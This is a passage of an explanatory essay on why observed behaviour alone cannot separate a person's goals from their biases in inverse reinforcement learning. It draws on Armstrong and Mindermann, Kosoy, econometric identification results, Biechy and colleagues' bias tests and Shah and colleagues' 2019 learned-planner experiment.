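Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a short program counts as simple even if it is very slow. A brain has to decide quickly, which might be a reason to penalise slow explanations too. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this in an appendix. The indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy, so a time penalty doesn't count against it. The greedy planner is slower because it has to run the policy once for every available action. A planner that can read the reward's source code avoids these repeated runs by recognising that the reward is built from the policy and running the policy once.

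Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner also fails, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward and the greedy pair has one of the simplest possible planners. Requiring the reward and planner to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow mixtures that use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

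Neural networks don't minimise Kolmogorov complexity, and in practice developers use cruder penalties, such as one on the size of the weights. In a note introducing *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's forum version of the argument, Rohin Shah wrote that the proof does not clearly carry over to such penalties, but he took it as a sign that they would not be enough either. This seems right, because although the propositions about simplicity apply only to one idealised prior, the theorem about rewards and planners applies to any learner that sees only behaviour.

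### Looking beyond behaviour

Asking people what they want adds no data beyond the policy, because speaking is something people do and Christiano's table already includes their answers. Those answers are informative about goals only if we assume that people report their goals accurately, at least in some circumstances. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption *normative* because observation alone cannot supply it.

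The process that generates the behaviour is a more promising source of information. In another appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and Bob has been playing the hand with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have taken his confidence as a sign that she will lose. These opposite goals lead to the same call.

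If Alice were a program, her source code could settle the question. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. A reader who trusts the variable names can tell the two apart. Brains have no named variables, so somebody would first have to establish that a certain pattern of activity represents the chance of winning, which would require a theory of how the brain represents things.

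Even complete and legible code may not be enough to separate goals from biases. Armstrong's forum post describes a simple machine that presses button A until an outsider presses button X, then presses button B until the outsider presses X again, and so on. Perhaps the machine likes A, and X forces it to act against its wishes. Perhaps it likes B, and X lets it press B freely. Or X may change what it likes. The code is the same in all three cases, and it is short enough for anyone to understand completely. One may doubt that there is any fact to discover about what such a simple machine likes. Unlike the machine, people have opinions about which influences on them count as coercion, but using those opinions as evidence again requires an assumption about when to believe them.

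### Assuming that people are good at getting what they want

None of the absurd decompositions describes a person who skilfully pursues a goal simpler than their behaviour. Several readers of Armstrong's post therefore proposed a prior that favours simple rewards paired with planners that are effective at achieving them. One argued that we can learn a lot from a single observation. If a man picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, he is unlikely to have the reverse of ordinary human preferences.

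Armstrong agreed that such constraints eliminate the degenerate pairs, but replied that a great many other wrong rewards would survive, many of them simpler than the right one. On this view, a designer who adds enough constraints to exclude them all has in effect written the right answer by hand. When Armstrong asked to see the constraints spelled out, the reader with the knife example sketched a scoring rule. It would start from a collection of things people did and did not do, and score each planner-reward pair partly by how well the pair, and the reward alone, predicted that behaviour. The reader admitted they did not know how to write such examples down formally.

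Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, turned the intuition into a formula, which *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) sets out. Leaving aside the choice of machine on which the programs run, the goal-directedness of a policy π is

g(π) = max over u of [ K(simplest policy that achieves u at least as well as π) − K(u) ]

where u is a candidate goal. The score is high when a goal is short to state but hard to achieve as well as the agent achieves it. The degenerate pairs do badly:

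- If the goal is zero everywhere, every policy achieves it equally well, including trivial ones, so the difference is about zero.
- If the goal is to do exactly what the person does, only the person's own policy achieves it, and the goal takes about as many bits to describe as the policy. The difference is again about zero.
- If the goal is the reverse of one that the person pursues well, almost any policy does better than the person's, and the difference is negative.

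So the measure separates a reward from its opposite, which simplicity alone might not do. But a program that searches through every possible plan is short, and in a finite world with unlimited time it would achieve any goal perfectly, so the first term could never exceed the second by more than a constant. The measure is informative only if the world is too open-ended for any program to find the best policy, or if the complexity of a policy also includes the computing time it needs.

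*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal that draws on Kosoy's work, applies the idea directly to human goals. It scores a person's skill at a candidate goal by the fraction of random policies that would do at least as well. If one in a thousand would, the skill is about 10 bits. A goal gains probability for every bit of skill it implies and loses probability for every bit it takes to describe. The proposal predicts that a person's mistakes will show up as a lower skill score, because writing each mistake into the goal as a special exception would take too many bits.

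Whether this happens depends on how one draws the random policies. Suppose a person faces n situations with two options each and chooses wrongly in a tenth of them, following some regular pattern. If all policies are equally likely, the person's skill at their true goal is about 0.53n bits, while their skill at the goal "do exactly what this person does" is n bits. The second goal takes more bits to describe because it includes the pattern of mistakes, but this extra length doesn't grow with n. If it is 10,000 bits, the second goal becomes the more probable one after about 21,000 situations, and more data strengthens the error. If simple policies are more likely than complicated ones, the second goal loses this advantage and scores roughly zero, as it does under Kosoy's measure.

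The proposal also acknowledges a problem that no choice of distribution will fix. People may be bad at pursuing the goals they would endorse, and the procedure would then return a simpler goal that they happen to pursue well. One of the readers who had suggested a similar prior to Armstrong noticed that it tends to pick out means instead of ends. A smoker, for example, is very competent at obtaining cigarettes. The person who takes cake on 73 per cent of afternoons chooses correctly 73 per cent of the time if they prefer cake and 27 per cent of the time if they prefer fruit, so a prior that rewards competence will favour cake. This keeps a real preference for cake from being absorbed into the model of bias, but it misreads anyone who prefers fruit and has a weakness for nearby cake.

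## Does the ambiguity remain when only ordinary biases are allowed?

The impossibility theorem allows psychologically implausible planners, such as one that always seeks the lowest reward. One response is to allow only a familiar bias, described by one or two unknown numbers. Economists have long worked in roughly this setting, trying to estimate people's patience and preferences from the same choices. They have found that a large ambiguity remains and have worked out which extra observations reduce it.

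### Patience and preference

The ambiguity appears even when the person has no bias and the only unknown, apart from the reward, is how patient they are. Suppose a student chooses each evening between writing and resting. Let u be the reward from an evening of writing compared with resting, which is negative if writing is unpleasant. Let G be how much better off the student will be from tomorrow onwards for having written, and let d be the discount factor that the student applies to tomorrow. If the student is Boltzmann-rational with a reliability of 1, then

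log [P(write) / P(rest)] = u + dG

Suppose G is 2 and the student writes on half of all evenings. The left-hand side is then 0, so u = −2d. A perfectly patient student who hates writing (d = 1, u = −2) behaves exactly like one who gives the future no weight and doesn't mind writing (d = 0, u = 0). The first would benefit from an assistant that took over the drafting, while the second would gain nothing.

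Rust proved in 1994 that choices alone do not determine the discount factor, and Magnac and Thesmar extended the result in 2002. Rawat and Rust explain why by counting unknowns. With ten situations and two actions, a policy consists of ten probabilities. Even if the observer knows what the person believes about the world and has fixed the reward of one action in every situation, there are still eleven unknowns, because the other action's ten rewards and the discount factor remain. For every discount factor, one set of rewards fits the behaviour perfectly.

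Fixing the reward of one action is also a substantial assumption, which Rawat and Rust call "far from innocuous". The example sets the value of resting to zero every evening, but resting may be much less pleasant the night before a deadline. If the assumption is wrong, the model can fit perfectly and still mispredict what the student would do in new circumstances.

Present bias adds another unknown. In the model economists use most, *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, today's rewards have full weight and a reward t days away has weight βδᵗ, where δ is an ordinary daily discount factor and β is the present-bias factor. This β is not the reliability coefficient in the Boltzmann formula. A person with β = 1 has no present bias, and a person with β = 0.5 gives everything after today half the weight it would otherwise have.

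Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, proved that every pair of values for β and δ fits the same choices equally well, each with its own set of rewards. Their proof works backwards from the last day, when there is no future to consider and choices reveal rewards directly. Those rewards determine G for the day before. Once G is known, exactly one value of u produces the observed choices for any given β and δ. The same step then repeats for each earlier day. The proof assumes the person is *sophisticated*, meaning they foresee their own future bias.

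A related result suggests that the ambiguity can matter in practice. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that when a person discounts hyperbolically, IRL generally cannot learn enough about the reward to identify the best policy.

### Changing the future and nothing else

Economists often separate patience from preference by finding something that changes the future consequences of a choice without changing its immediate reward. The assumption that the immediate reward stays the same is an *exclusion restriction*. Suppose the student's department announces a prize for finished papers, which raises G from 2 to 3. The student now writes on 62 per cent of evenings, so the log-odds have risen from 0 to about 0.5. If writing is as pleasant as before, this increase equals d × (3 − 2), so d is about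 0.5 and u is about −1.

The calculation holds only if the prize doesn't change u. If the prize makes writing more exciting, it may have raised u by 0.5, and the student may not care about tomorrow at all.

*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) collects real examples of exclusion restrictions. In one study of American drug insurance, patients paid 25 per cent of their costs while the year's total was between $275 and $2,510, then the full cost until the total reached $5,726. Patients who look ahead cut back as they approach the $2,510 threshold, whereas those who think only of today cut back after they cross it. The exclusion restriction is that a given drug benefits a patient equally at either of two spending levels below the threshold. It would fail if patients who had already spent more were sicker and needed the drug more.

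A valid exclusion restriction can leave more than one possible discount factor. Abbring and Daljord construct a case in which 0.34 and 0.95 both fit. When there are many periods, G depends on the discount factor, so weak concern for a large future difference can produce the same response as strong concern for a small one. Abbring and Daljord prove that one restriction normally leaves only a finite number of candidates, apart from values very close to 1. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) instead identifies the discount factor from assumptions about the shape of the payoff function.

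Separating β from δ takes at least two exclusion restrictions. In the simplest case it also takes three periods, because a choice between today and tomorrow depends only on the product βδ. The two factors have different effects only when the person choosing today has to consider how they will weigh tomorrow against the day after once tomorrow comes. Abbring and colleagues show that this difference is usually enough to identify both factors in principle, but that realistic amounts of data give good estimates of the product and poor estimates of the individual factors.

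They recommend looking for the preference reversals that define present bias, such as the switch from waiting for $110 to taking $100 immediately. Another possible sign is a willingness to restrict one's own future choices, for example by locking away savings, which suggests that the person expects a reversal and wants to prevent it.

### Leaving it until the deadline

In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) asked what an observer can learn from when a person completes a task. The person has a deadline, and the net benefit of doing the task varies randomly from day to day. The person may therefore put it off because of present bias, or because tomorrow may be a better day to do it.

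Heidhues and Strack simplify the observer's job by assuming that the daily payoffs all come from one unchanging distribution. They also assume the observer knows the exact probability that the person does the task on each day if it is still undone. They prove that this probability never falls as the deadline approaches, with or without present bias, so a last-minute rush is not evidence of bias. Waiting becomes less attractive near the deadline because fewer days remain on which the task might be easier.

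They also prove the converse. For any sequence of probabilities that never falls and stays strictly between 0 and 1, and any β and δ, some distribution of daily payoffs makes a person with that β and δ behave exactly as the sequence describes. The proof covers people who fully foresee their own bias and people who don't foresee it at all, but not those in between.

In a two-day version, a student must submit a form today or tomorrow, and the effort required each day is equally likely to be 1 or 3. An unbiased student expects tomorrow's effort to be 2 on average, so they submit today if today's effort is 1, which happens half the time. A student with β = 0.5 feels tomorrow's expected effort as only 1, so they have no reason to submit today even when today's effort is 1. But if the harder days require an effort of 5 instead of 3 from this student, tomorrow's expected effort is 3 and feels like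 1.5, so they also submit today half the time. An observer who sees when each form arrives, but not how much effort it took, can't distinguish this student from the unbiased one.

Completion times alone give no information about β, δ or whether the person foresees their own bias, but they can refute the whole model if one person's probability of completing the task falls as the deadline approaches. Even knowing the mean and variance of the daily payoffs doesn't rule out a perfectly patient, unbiased person if the penalty for missing the deadline is unknown or the task is compulsory.

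In practice, researchers assume a particular shape for the payoff distribution, and that assumption can produce a bias where none exists. Heidhues and Strack simulated an unbiased person with five days to complete a task and payoffs drawn from a uniform distribution. Their imaginary analyst knows the exact completion probabilities, the mean and variance of the payoffs, and that δ is 1. The analyst's only mistake is the shape of the distribution:

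| Assumed distribution | Estimated β (the true value is 1) |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.63 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 |

The logistic row matters most for IRL because the logistic distribution gives the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two actions. An analyst who made this standard assumption would conclude that the person gives the future about a quarter less weight than they really do. This is close to absorption, because the bias model treats a sensible decision to wait for an easier day as bias. The normal and logistic models also fit so well that an analyst could hardly detect the mistake with a data set of realistic size. A longer deadline doesn't help, as the estimates remain well below 1 with 30 or 60 days. When the simulated person is biased, with β at 0.9, and unaware of it, the estimates eventually move further from the truth as the number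 of days grows.

The observer can infer more by also learning each day what the undone task is worth to the person, for instance by asking what they would pay for someone else to file their tax return immediately. The value of waiting should drop faster as the days run out if the person is waiting for an easier day than if they are merely impatient. For a sophisticated person whose utility is linear in money, Heidhues and Strack derive exactly which values of β and δ remain possible. In their example, five days of such data leave every β from 0.82 to 1.28 possible, even when the observer knows that δ is 1. Twenty days determine β closely, but only if the observer knows δ. Otherwise a β of 0.84 still fits.

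The result applies to this kind of task and does not show that present bias is undetectable. In the quasi-hyperbolic model, only a present-biased person would pay to remove one of their own future options. But a present-biased person may not want to do this. In the deadline problem, even one who foresees their own procrastination never wants an earlier deadline, because it would leave them fewer chances of an easy day.

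### Misperceiving what happens

Present bias changes how people weigh outcomes, but people can also misperceive the outcomes themselves. The proof by Biechy and colleagues that choices alone cannot reveal a fixed misperception rests on a short calculation. Suppose an option succeeds with probability μ. The person registers a real success as a success with probability u (no longer the reward from writing) and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. They see a success either when one occurs and they register it, or when a failure occurs and they misread it. The probability of a perceived success is therefore

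ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

In one of the simulations, u is 0.75 and v is 0.15. Four options that really succeed 20, 50, 60 and 35 per cent of the time then appear to succeed 27, 45, 51 and 36 per cent of the time. An accurate person whose options really have these second rates sees successes equally often, so if the two start with the same beliefs, they update them in the same way in every round. (Both choose by *Thompson sampling*: they draw a plausible success rate for each option from their current beliefs and take the option with the highest draw.)

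Biechy and colleagues checked the proof by training classifiers to tell the two kinds of user apart using up to 800 choices. The classifiers' accuracy was 0.500 ± 0.003, the same as guessing. The best possible decision rule did no better, as the theorem requires.

This confound mixes up a bias with payoffs that the observer cannot see. Both people want successes, so it doesn't hide a difference in their ultimate goals, but it can still mislead a helper about which option serves those goals. Rewriting the formula as ν = v + (u − v)μ shows that the misperception preserves the ranking of the options when u is larger than v and reverses it when u is smaller. When the ranking is reversed, someone who seems to have found the best option may have settled on the worst. An observer who sees the real payoffs can tell the two people apart, and in the simulations that observer's beliefs moved towards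 the right answer as the record grew.

### Forcing an option to fail

Confirmation bias, by contrast, can trap a person with a bad option indefinitely in the model that Biechy and colleagues use. The person always registers successes, but the more they expect an option to succeed, the more likely they are to misread its failures as successes. In a simulation with four options, the biased users had lost 17 times as much as the unbiased ones after 1,000 rounds.

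The observer can also use the trap to test for bias, by picking an option the person already trusts and making it fail repeatedly. An unbiased person soon gives up on it, while a strongly biased one perceives repeated successes and keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite run of failures separates the two types as reliably as the observer likes, provided the person starts out confident enough and the bias is strong enough.

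In the simulations, the test reached 95 per cent accuracy after about 16 rounds when the observer dictated the user's choices. It took 27 rounds when the user chose freely and the observer intervened only if they picked the test option. The theoretical worst-case bound for the dictated version was 260 rounds, far more than the simulations needed. The free-choice version imposed fewer failures on unbiased users, about 10 on average instead of 16, because they soon stopped choosing the test option. It was less reliable when the bias was weaker, and in one such setting it failed to separate the two types of user within 600 rounds.

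The test cannot always detect a fixed misperception. When v = 0, the person never mistakes a failure for a success, so they see a forced failure just as an accurate person would. Biechy and colleagues prove that no schedule of forced failures can then distinguish the biased person from the accurate one with different options. Forced successes would expose one such person, the user who overlooks half of all successes, but the paper analyses only forced failures. When v is above zero, forced failures affect the two people differently, but nobody has worked out how many an observer would need to tell them apart.

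All these figures come from simulated users, and the guarantees hold only if real people behave like the model. Biechy and colleagues note that real choices may also reflect habits, attitudes to risk or changing goals. They consider even 16 consecutive failures far too disruptive for real use and argue that fabricating outcomes should be prohibited.

A more basic limitation for separating goals from biases is that the test assumes the person wants successes. Someone who keeps returning to an unreliable café because they like the owner would also stay through 16 bad meals, and the test would classify this loyalty as confirmation bias.

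### Variation with a known effect

Restricting the bias to a familiar kind therefore rules out the absurd planners, but some ambiguity remains. A change in the person's situation reduces it if the observer already knows how the change affects the reward or the bias. For example, the prize reveals patience if it leaves the pleasure of writing unchanged. Swapping the cake and the fruit reveals the pull of nearby food if that pull is equally strong in both positions. Forced failures reveal confirmation bias if the person cares only about success.

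Rawat and Rust report two similar results from inverse reinforcement learning. An observer who already knows how a person plans can determine that person's reward, up to an added constant, by watching them in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. An observer who watches experts with different planning horizons can identify both the rewards and the discount factor. Both methods assume that the reward stays the same when the environment or planning horizon changes.

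Data can sometimes show that such an assumption is false. Abbring and Daljord prove that an exclusion restriction rules out some patterns of choice that the unrestricted model could explain. But a false restriction may still fit the data. For instance, if the prize makes writing more pleasant, the student may make exactly the same choices as a more patient student whom the prize affects only through the future. The observer needs some other reason to believe that the reward has stayed the same, or a task in which the reward is known from the start.

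## What happened when a planner and rewards were trained together?

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tested whether a system could learn a person's biases and goals together without being told which biases to look for. They trained a neural network on the behaviour of simulated people. Because they had chosen these people's rewards and biases themselves, they could measure how good the inferred rewards were. In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues reran the benchmark, and their method matched or exceeded the leading 2019 algorithm for every simulated person. The older experiment still deserves a close look because Shah and colleagues also recorded how well each system predicted behaviour, and those results differ sharply from the reward scores.

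### Twelve simulated people

Each person is in a grid of 14 by 14 squares, up to half of them walls, with rewards or penalties on seven squares. The person can move in four directions or stay put, but sometimes a move takes them sideways instead. Shah and colleagues generated random grids and gave each algorithm 8,000 complete policies. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

Six of the people make no random errors. One of them plans perfectly, and the other five have one bias each. Two are hyperbolic discounters. The naive discounter may stop at a small reward on the way to a larger one, while the sophisticated discounter foresees the temptation and takes a longer, riskier route to avoid it. The other three are myopic, overconfident and underconfident. The underconfident person overestimates how often moves will go wrong and makes long detours around penalties.

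The other six are noisy versions of the same people. They calculate the value of each action in the same way, with the same mistakes, but choose actions with Boltzmann probabilities instead of always taking the one that seems best.

### A network that plans

The learned planner is a *value iteration network*, whose layers imitate a standard planning algorithm. Value iteration starts with rough values for every square and improves them by repeating one calculation:

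Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from square s to square s′, the sum runs over the possible next squares, and the maximum is over the actions available there. Each repetition spreads information about a reward one step further across the grid. In the network, one layer combines the values of neighbouring squares and another picks the largest result. Training sets the weights that represent T, so the network can learn a distorted model of where moves lead, such as one an overconfident person might hold.

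Shah and colleagues allowed the network ten repetitions. Shah told AXRP that this was probably too few for it to plan perfectly, and the resulting inaccuracy mattered.

They tried two main ways of training the network. Algorithm 1 is given the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 policies. It fits the planner to these, then freezes the planner and infers the rewards for the other 1,000.

Algorithm 2 is given none of the person's rewards. It first trains the planner, a neural network, to imitate an optimal agent in 7,000 extra simulated grids, on the assumption that real people plan fairly well. It then holds the planner fixed while it infers a provisional reward for each of the 8,000 policies, and finally adjusts the planner and all the rewards together. Shah and colleagues also tested versions that skip the imitation step, and versions that alternate between adjusting the planner and the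 rewards.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same network to imitate either optimal or Boltzmann-rational people, then inferred rewards without adapting it to the actual person. These systems assume a planner instead of learning one. Because they use the same network, any difference in their scores comes from the assumption and not from the network's inaccuracy.

Shah and colleagues scored an inferred reward by giving it to a perfect planner and measuring how much true reward the resulting policy earned, as a percentage of the maximum. Shah explained on AXRP that a random reward would score about zero because the true rewards are roughly symmetric around zero.

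### Rewards and predictions side by side

An appendix to the paper has one table of these scores and another of how often each system predicted the person's next move on new grids, where the rewards stayed in place but the walls had moved. The paper doesn't average the prediction scores, so the averages below are plain means of that table's twelve rows. All figures are percentages.

| System | Reward recovered: average | Reward recovered: optimal person | Moves predicted: average | Moves predicted: optimal person |
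|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Algorithm 2 (near-optimal start, joint training) | 86.4 | 88.5 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| Near-optimal start, alternating training | 85.0 | 86.2 | 60.7 | 62.8 |
| Assumes a Boltzmann-rational person | 79.7 | 73.9 | 59.4 | 59.8 |
| Exact planner | 71.9 | 98.1 | 24.1 | 25.7 |
| Assumes an optimal person | 67.0 | 87.3 | 58.8 | 61.3 |
| No near-optimal start, joint training | 2.6 | 2.6 | 69.1 | 72.4 |
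| No near-optimal start, alternating training | −3.9 | −4.2 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

On average, both main algorithms recovered more reward than either fixed assumption, optimality or Boltzmann rationality. But most of the improvement came from handling random errors. For the six people who made no random errors, the assumption of optimality recovered about 87 per cent, and so did both algorithms. For the six noisy people, it recovered only 47 per cent, while the Boltzmann assumption recovered 85. Choosing between the two assumptions based only on whether a person was noisy would have recovered an average of 85.7 per cent, within a percentage point of Algorithm 2.

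Algorithm 1 beat that figure by almost four points, and nearly all of the gain came from two people, the noisy hyperbolic discounters. It recovered 98.5 per cent for the naive one and 98.8 per cent for the sophisticated one, compared with 77.3 and 74.5 under the Boltzmann assumption. These two cases are the best evidence in the paper that a network can learn a systematic bias and correct for it. The known rewards helped little for the other people. Algorithm 1 scored below Algorithm 2 for six of the twelve people, and Shah told AXRP that he had expected a much larger advantage. According to the paper, this is because only Algorithm 2 benefits from starting near optimal, a starting point that suits most of these people.

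### What the exact planner adds

Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planner to find out how much the network's inaccuracy had worsened the results. Gradient descent needs smooth functions, so they used *soft* value iteration, which replaces the maximum of a set of values with the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. For values of 3 and 1, this gives 3.13 instead of 3.

For the optimal person, the exact planner recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward, about ten points more than either algorithm. According to the paper's abstract, the benefit of learning the planner "is dwarfed by the loss" from using a neural network to plan. This fairly describes the results for the six people who make no random errors. The exact planner recovered the most reward for all six, averaging 96 per cent, although five had biases that it did not model.

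For the noisy people, the exact planner averaged 48 per cent, and for the noisy version of the optimal person it recovered just 8.7 per cent. A planner that allows for little random error probably has to treat each mistake as something the person wanted. Exact planning therefore did best only where people acted without noise, as the planner assumed, and over all twelve people it did worse than both learning algorithms.

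The five systematic biases also did surprisingly little harm. The exact planner recovered 96.1 per cent of the naive discounter's reward even though it assumed no hyperbolic discounting. Shah and colleagues suggest that if a person eventually reaches the best square, a system that assumes optimality can identify that square and get a high score just by sending the person there. Shah also said on AXRP that the score depended mostly on finding the highest reward in the grid. A system could therefore miss several of a person's smaller goals and still score well. The test is good at detecting a reward that is entirely wrong, but it may miss a bias model that has absorbed only part of what someone wants.

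### The best predictions came with a useless reward

Shah and colleagues discuss the reward scores in detail but say little about the prediction scores. Comparing the two tables shows that a method's predictive accuracy did not indicate the quality of the reward it inferred. Joint training without the near-optimal start predicted moves best for all twelve people, yet it recovered almost none of the available reward.

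The prediction scores cannot get very high because several moves are often equally good, and a system can then pick a different good move from the one the person chose. Random guessing among five actions would be right 20 per cent of the time.

The comparison between Algorithm 2 and alternating training without the near-optimal start is even clearer. The two systems predicted the optimal person's moves almost equally well, at 63.6 and 63.0 per cent. But Algorithm 2 recovered 88.5 per cent of the reward, while the other system recovered −4.2 per cent, so acting on its inferred reward was slightly worse than earning nothing.

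The learned planner seems to have absorbed the reward even though the optimal person had no bias, so their true planner was the ideal one. An ideal planner given the inferred reward earned nothing of value, but the learned planner used the same reward to predict the person's moves as well as Algorithm 2 did. The learned planner must therefore have been far from ideal, and it accounted for behaviour that the person's goals had produced.

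The runs seem to have ended with rewards that had no consistent relation to the true ones. The average could also have been near zero if some runs had found the true reward and others its exact opposite, but then the scores would have varied enormously between runs, and the reported margin of error is only 1.2 points. On AXRP, Shah called the result of such training "nonsense", meaning a planner and a reward that together produce the right behaviour, although the reward is arbitrary by itself.

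### Three oddities in the tables

Joint training without the near-optimal start has the same reward score, 2.6 ± 3.7, for all twelve people. Twelve separate experiments would be very unlikely to give identical scores. The table may contain an error, or the rewards may have stayed at their random starting values. But if they did, it is hard to see how the system could have predicted 72.4 per cent of an optimal person's moves without having learned where the rewards were. The version with alternating training has scores that vary by person, from −0.8 to −8.7, and supports the same conclusion.

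The paper is also inconsistent about which method it calls "Algorithm 2". The main text gives Algorithm 2 a score of 86.2 per cent for the optimal person, which is the appendix figure for alternating training. Elsewhere the paper describes Algorithm 2 as training the planner and rewards jointly, and the appendix figure for that version is 88.5 per cent. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion here.

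The exact planner's predictions are also puzzling. With a nearly correct reward, the planner should predict an optimal person well, but it was right only 25.7 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Ties between equally good moves can't be the whole explanation, because the other systems faced the same ties. The low accuracy may have more to do with how the planner chose among moves, or how the accuracy was calculated, than with the reward it had inferred. The planner's 98.1 per cent reward score therefore doesn't prove that poor prediction can accompany an excellent reward.

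### Shah's later view

The paper calls the findings mixed and recommends a middle ground between flexible learning and built-in knowledge of human biases. Shah was less hopeful in interviews. In the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), recorded before the paper appeared at a conference, he placed the results "more on the negative side". He said the results had not shown that the approach would never work, but the problem seemed very hard and he wasn't sure how to get around it.

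Part of his doubt was about the goal of the research. He argued that even a perfect account of what people want now would be a poor thing to optimise far into the future, because people haven't yet worked out what they would want in very different circumstances. He preferred AI systems that do what people currently mean and adjust as people change their minds.

By the AXRP interview two years later, Shah also mostly accepted a defence of the Boltzmann model. The defence is that a useful model of a person has to give every action a reasonable probability and rank better actions above worse ones, and the Boltzmann formula is a natural way to do both. He still thought the model would probably lead to the wrong reward when people make systematic mistakes. He was "not at all convinced" that the paper would matter for aligning artificial general intelligence. He expected a helpful AI system to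 learn mainly by reading, asking questions and checking its plans with people, and much less than a fifth of the work to resemble inverse reinforcement learning.

### Testing for absorption

Developers usually check a model by testing its predictions on data it hasn't seen. Shah and colleagues did this, but the test did not reveal that the inferred rewards were useless, even with the walls moved. They found the failure by using tasks with known rewards. The developer keeps some of these tasks out of training, lets the system infer the reward from behaviour alone, and compares the result with the true reward. One such test would have been enough to tell apart the two systems that predicted equally well.

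The learned reward needs to be evaluated without the learned planner. On AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked whether the score came from the learned planner and reward together, and Shah replied that a perfect planner had replaced the learned one. If the evaluation had used the learned planner, the planner and the useless reward would together have reproduced much of the person's behaviour, and the reward would have looked successful.

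In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) showed a similar problem in systems that learn a reward from comparisons between pairs of behaviours. Developers often judge such a reward by the policy that trained alongside it. McKinney and colleagues instead froze the reward, trained a new policy on it from scratch, and measured how much true reward the new policy earned. In a simulated running task, giving the original policy more training improved its performance but made the new policies worse. In a small world of two rooms, some new policies earned almost no true reward. The simulated judges had no systematic biases, so absorbed bias did not cause these failures, but retraining from scratch would help to reveal absorption too.

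The difficulty with real people is knowing their reward. Filan mentioned an experimental design from economics that pays participants in lottery tickets. If a person would rather win than not, and values a gamble in proportion to the chance of winning, then doubling that chance makes the payment twice as good, whatever the prize is worth to them. The design still assumes that people handle probabilities correctly, which overconfident and underconfident people don't.

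Two easier checks need no known rewards, but each can detect only some cases. One is to give the planner the reward inferred for a different task. If its predictions stay the same, the planner is ignoring the reward, like the indifferent planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. *CALR* (2026) describes a similar test on an AI system that is supposed to solve problems through an intermediate hidden representation. The system needed a representation to be present but hardly used its content. It answered 43 per cent of questions correctly with the original representation, 42 per cent with one from a different problem, and 1 per cent with the representation removed.

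A short calculation shows why such a result matters. Write z for the hidden quantity (here the reward) and x for the observed behaviour. By Bayes' rule,

p(z|x) = p(x|z) p(z) / p(x)

If the behaviour x is equally likely under every reward z, then p(x|z) = p(x), so p(z|x) = p(z) and the system learns nothing about the reward from the behaviour. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) proves the converse, that if the data leave beliefs about a hidden variable unchanged, the data cannot identify that variable within that model.

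A swap could help to explain the repeated score of 2.6. If the predictions were about as good after the swap, the planner had stopped using the rewards. If they got much worse, the rewards contained information about the person's goals in a form that only that planner could use. But a planner can pass the swap test and still be wrong. Suppose a system has inferred that someone prefers fruit by one unit and has a pull of two units towards nearby cake. If the tester changes the preference to one unit in favour of cake, the predicted share of cake choices rises from 73 to 95 per cent. This shows that the planner uses the reward, but not that the person prefers fruit, because a planner that reverses every reward would also pass.

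The other check is to train the system several times with different random seeds and compare the inferred rewards. If the runs predict behaviour equally well but infer different rewards, the data do not determine which reward is correct. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) used this method to show that models with equal accuracy on ordinary test data can behave differently in harder tests. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found the same pattern in 25 reward models for chatbots. They were about equally accurate on familiar data, but their outputs differed on new kinds of data, especially when they were built from language models pretrained with different seeds. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models with the same training data and underlying language model still gave substantially different scores to the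 same answers.

Agreement between seeds is much weaker evidence than disagreement. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined two AI judges that differed only in their training seed. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and the second judge added only 0.11 to the effective number of independent judges. Runs of Algorithm 2 would also tend to agree because they all start from a planner trained to be optimal. In the cake example, every run with the same starting values and learning rates reaches the same split between preference and pull, whether or not that split is correct.

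## Does calibration on tasks with known rewards solve the problem?

Tasks with known rewards can expose a faulty bias model, and they can also help to build a good one. In a *calibration task*, the observer already knows what the person wants, so the observer can infer the planner from the person's behaviour. The observer can then use that planner to solve for the reward in a task where it is unknown.

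### Measuring the pull of nearby cake

In the cake example, the person's afternoons established only that D + b = 1. Suppose an experimenter now offers the same person two tokens every day, one at hand and one across the room. The far token is worth half a unit more to the person, so D is −0.5. The person takes the token at hand 62 per cent of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.5. Therefore

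−0.5 + b = 0.5

and b is 1. If the pull is equally strong in the kitchen, D = 1 − 1 = 0. The person likes cake and fruit equally and mostly takes the cake because it is nearer.

More data now helps, which it did not before. After 100 choices in each task, a 95 per cent confidence interval for D runs from about −0.6 to 0.6, and after 10,000 it is a tenth as wide.

This calculation takes the person's reliability, β, to be 1. If β is unknown, the log-odds are βD + b, and a single calibration task leaves even the direction of the preference open:

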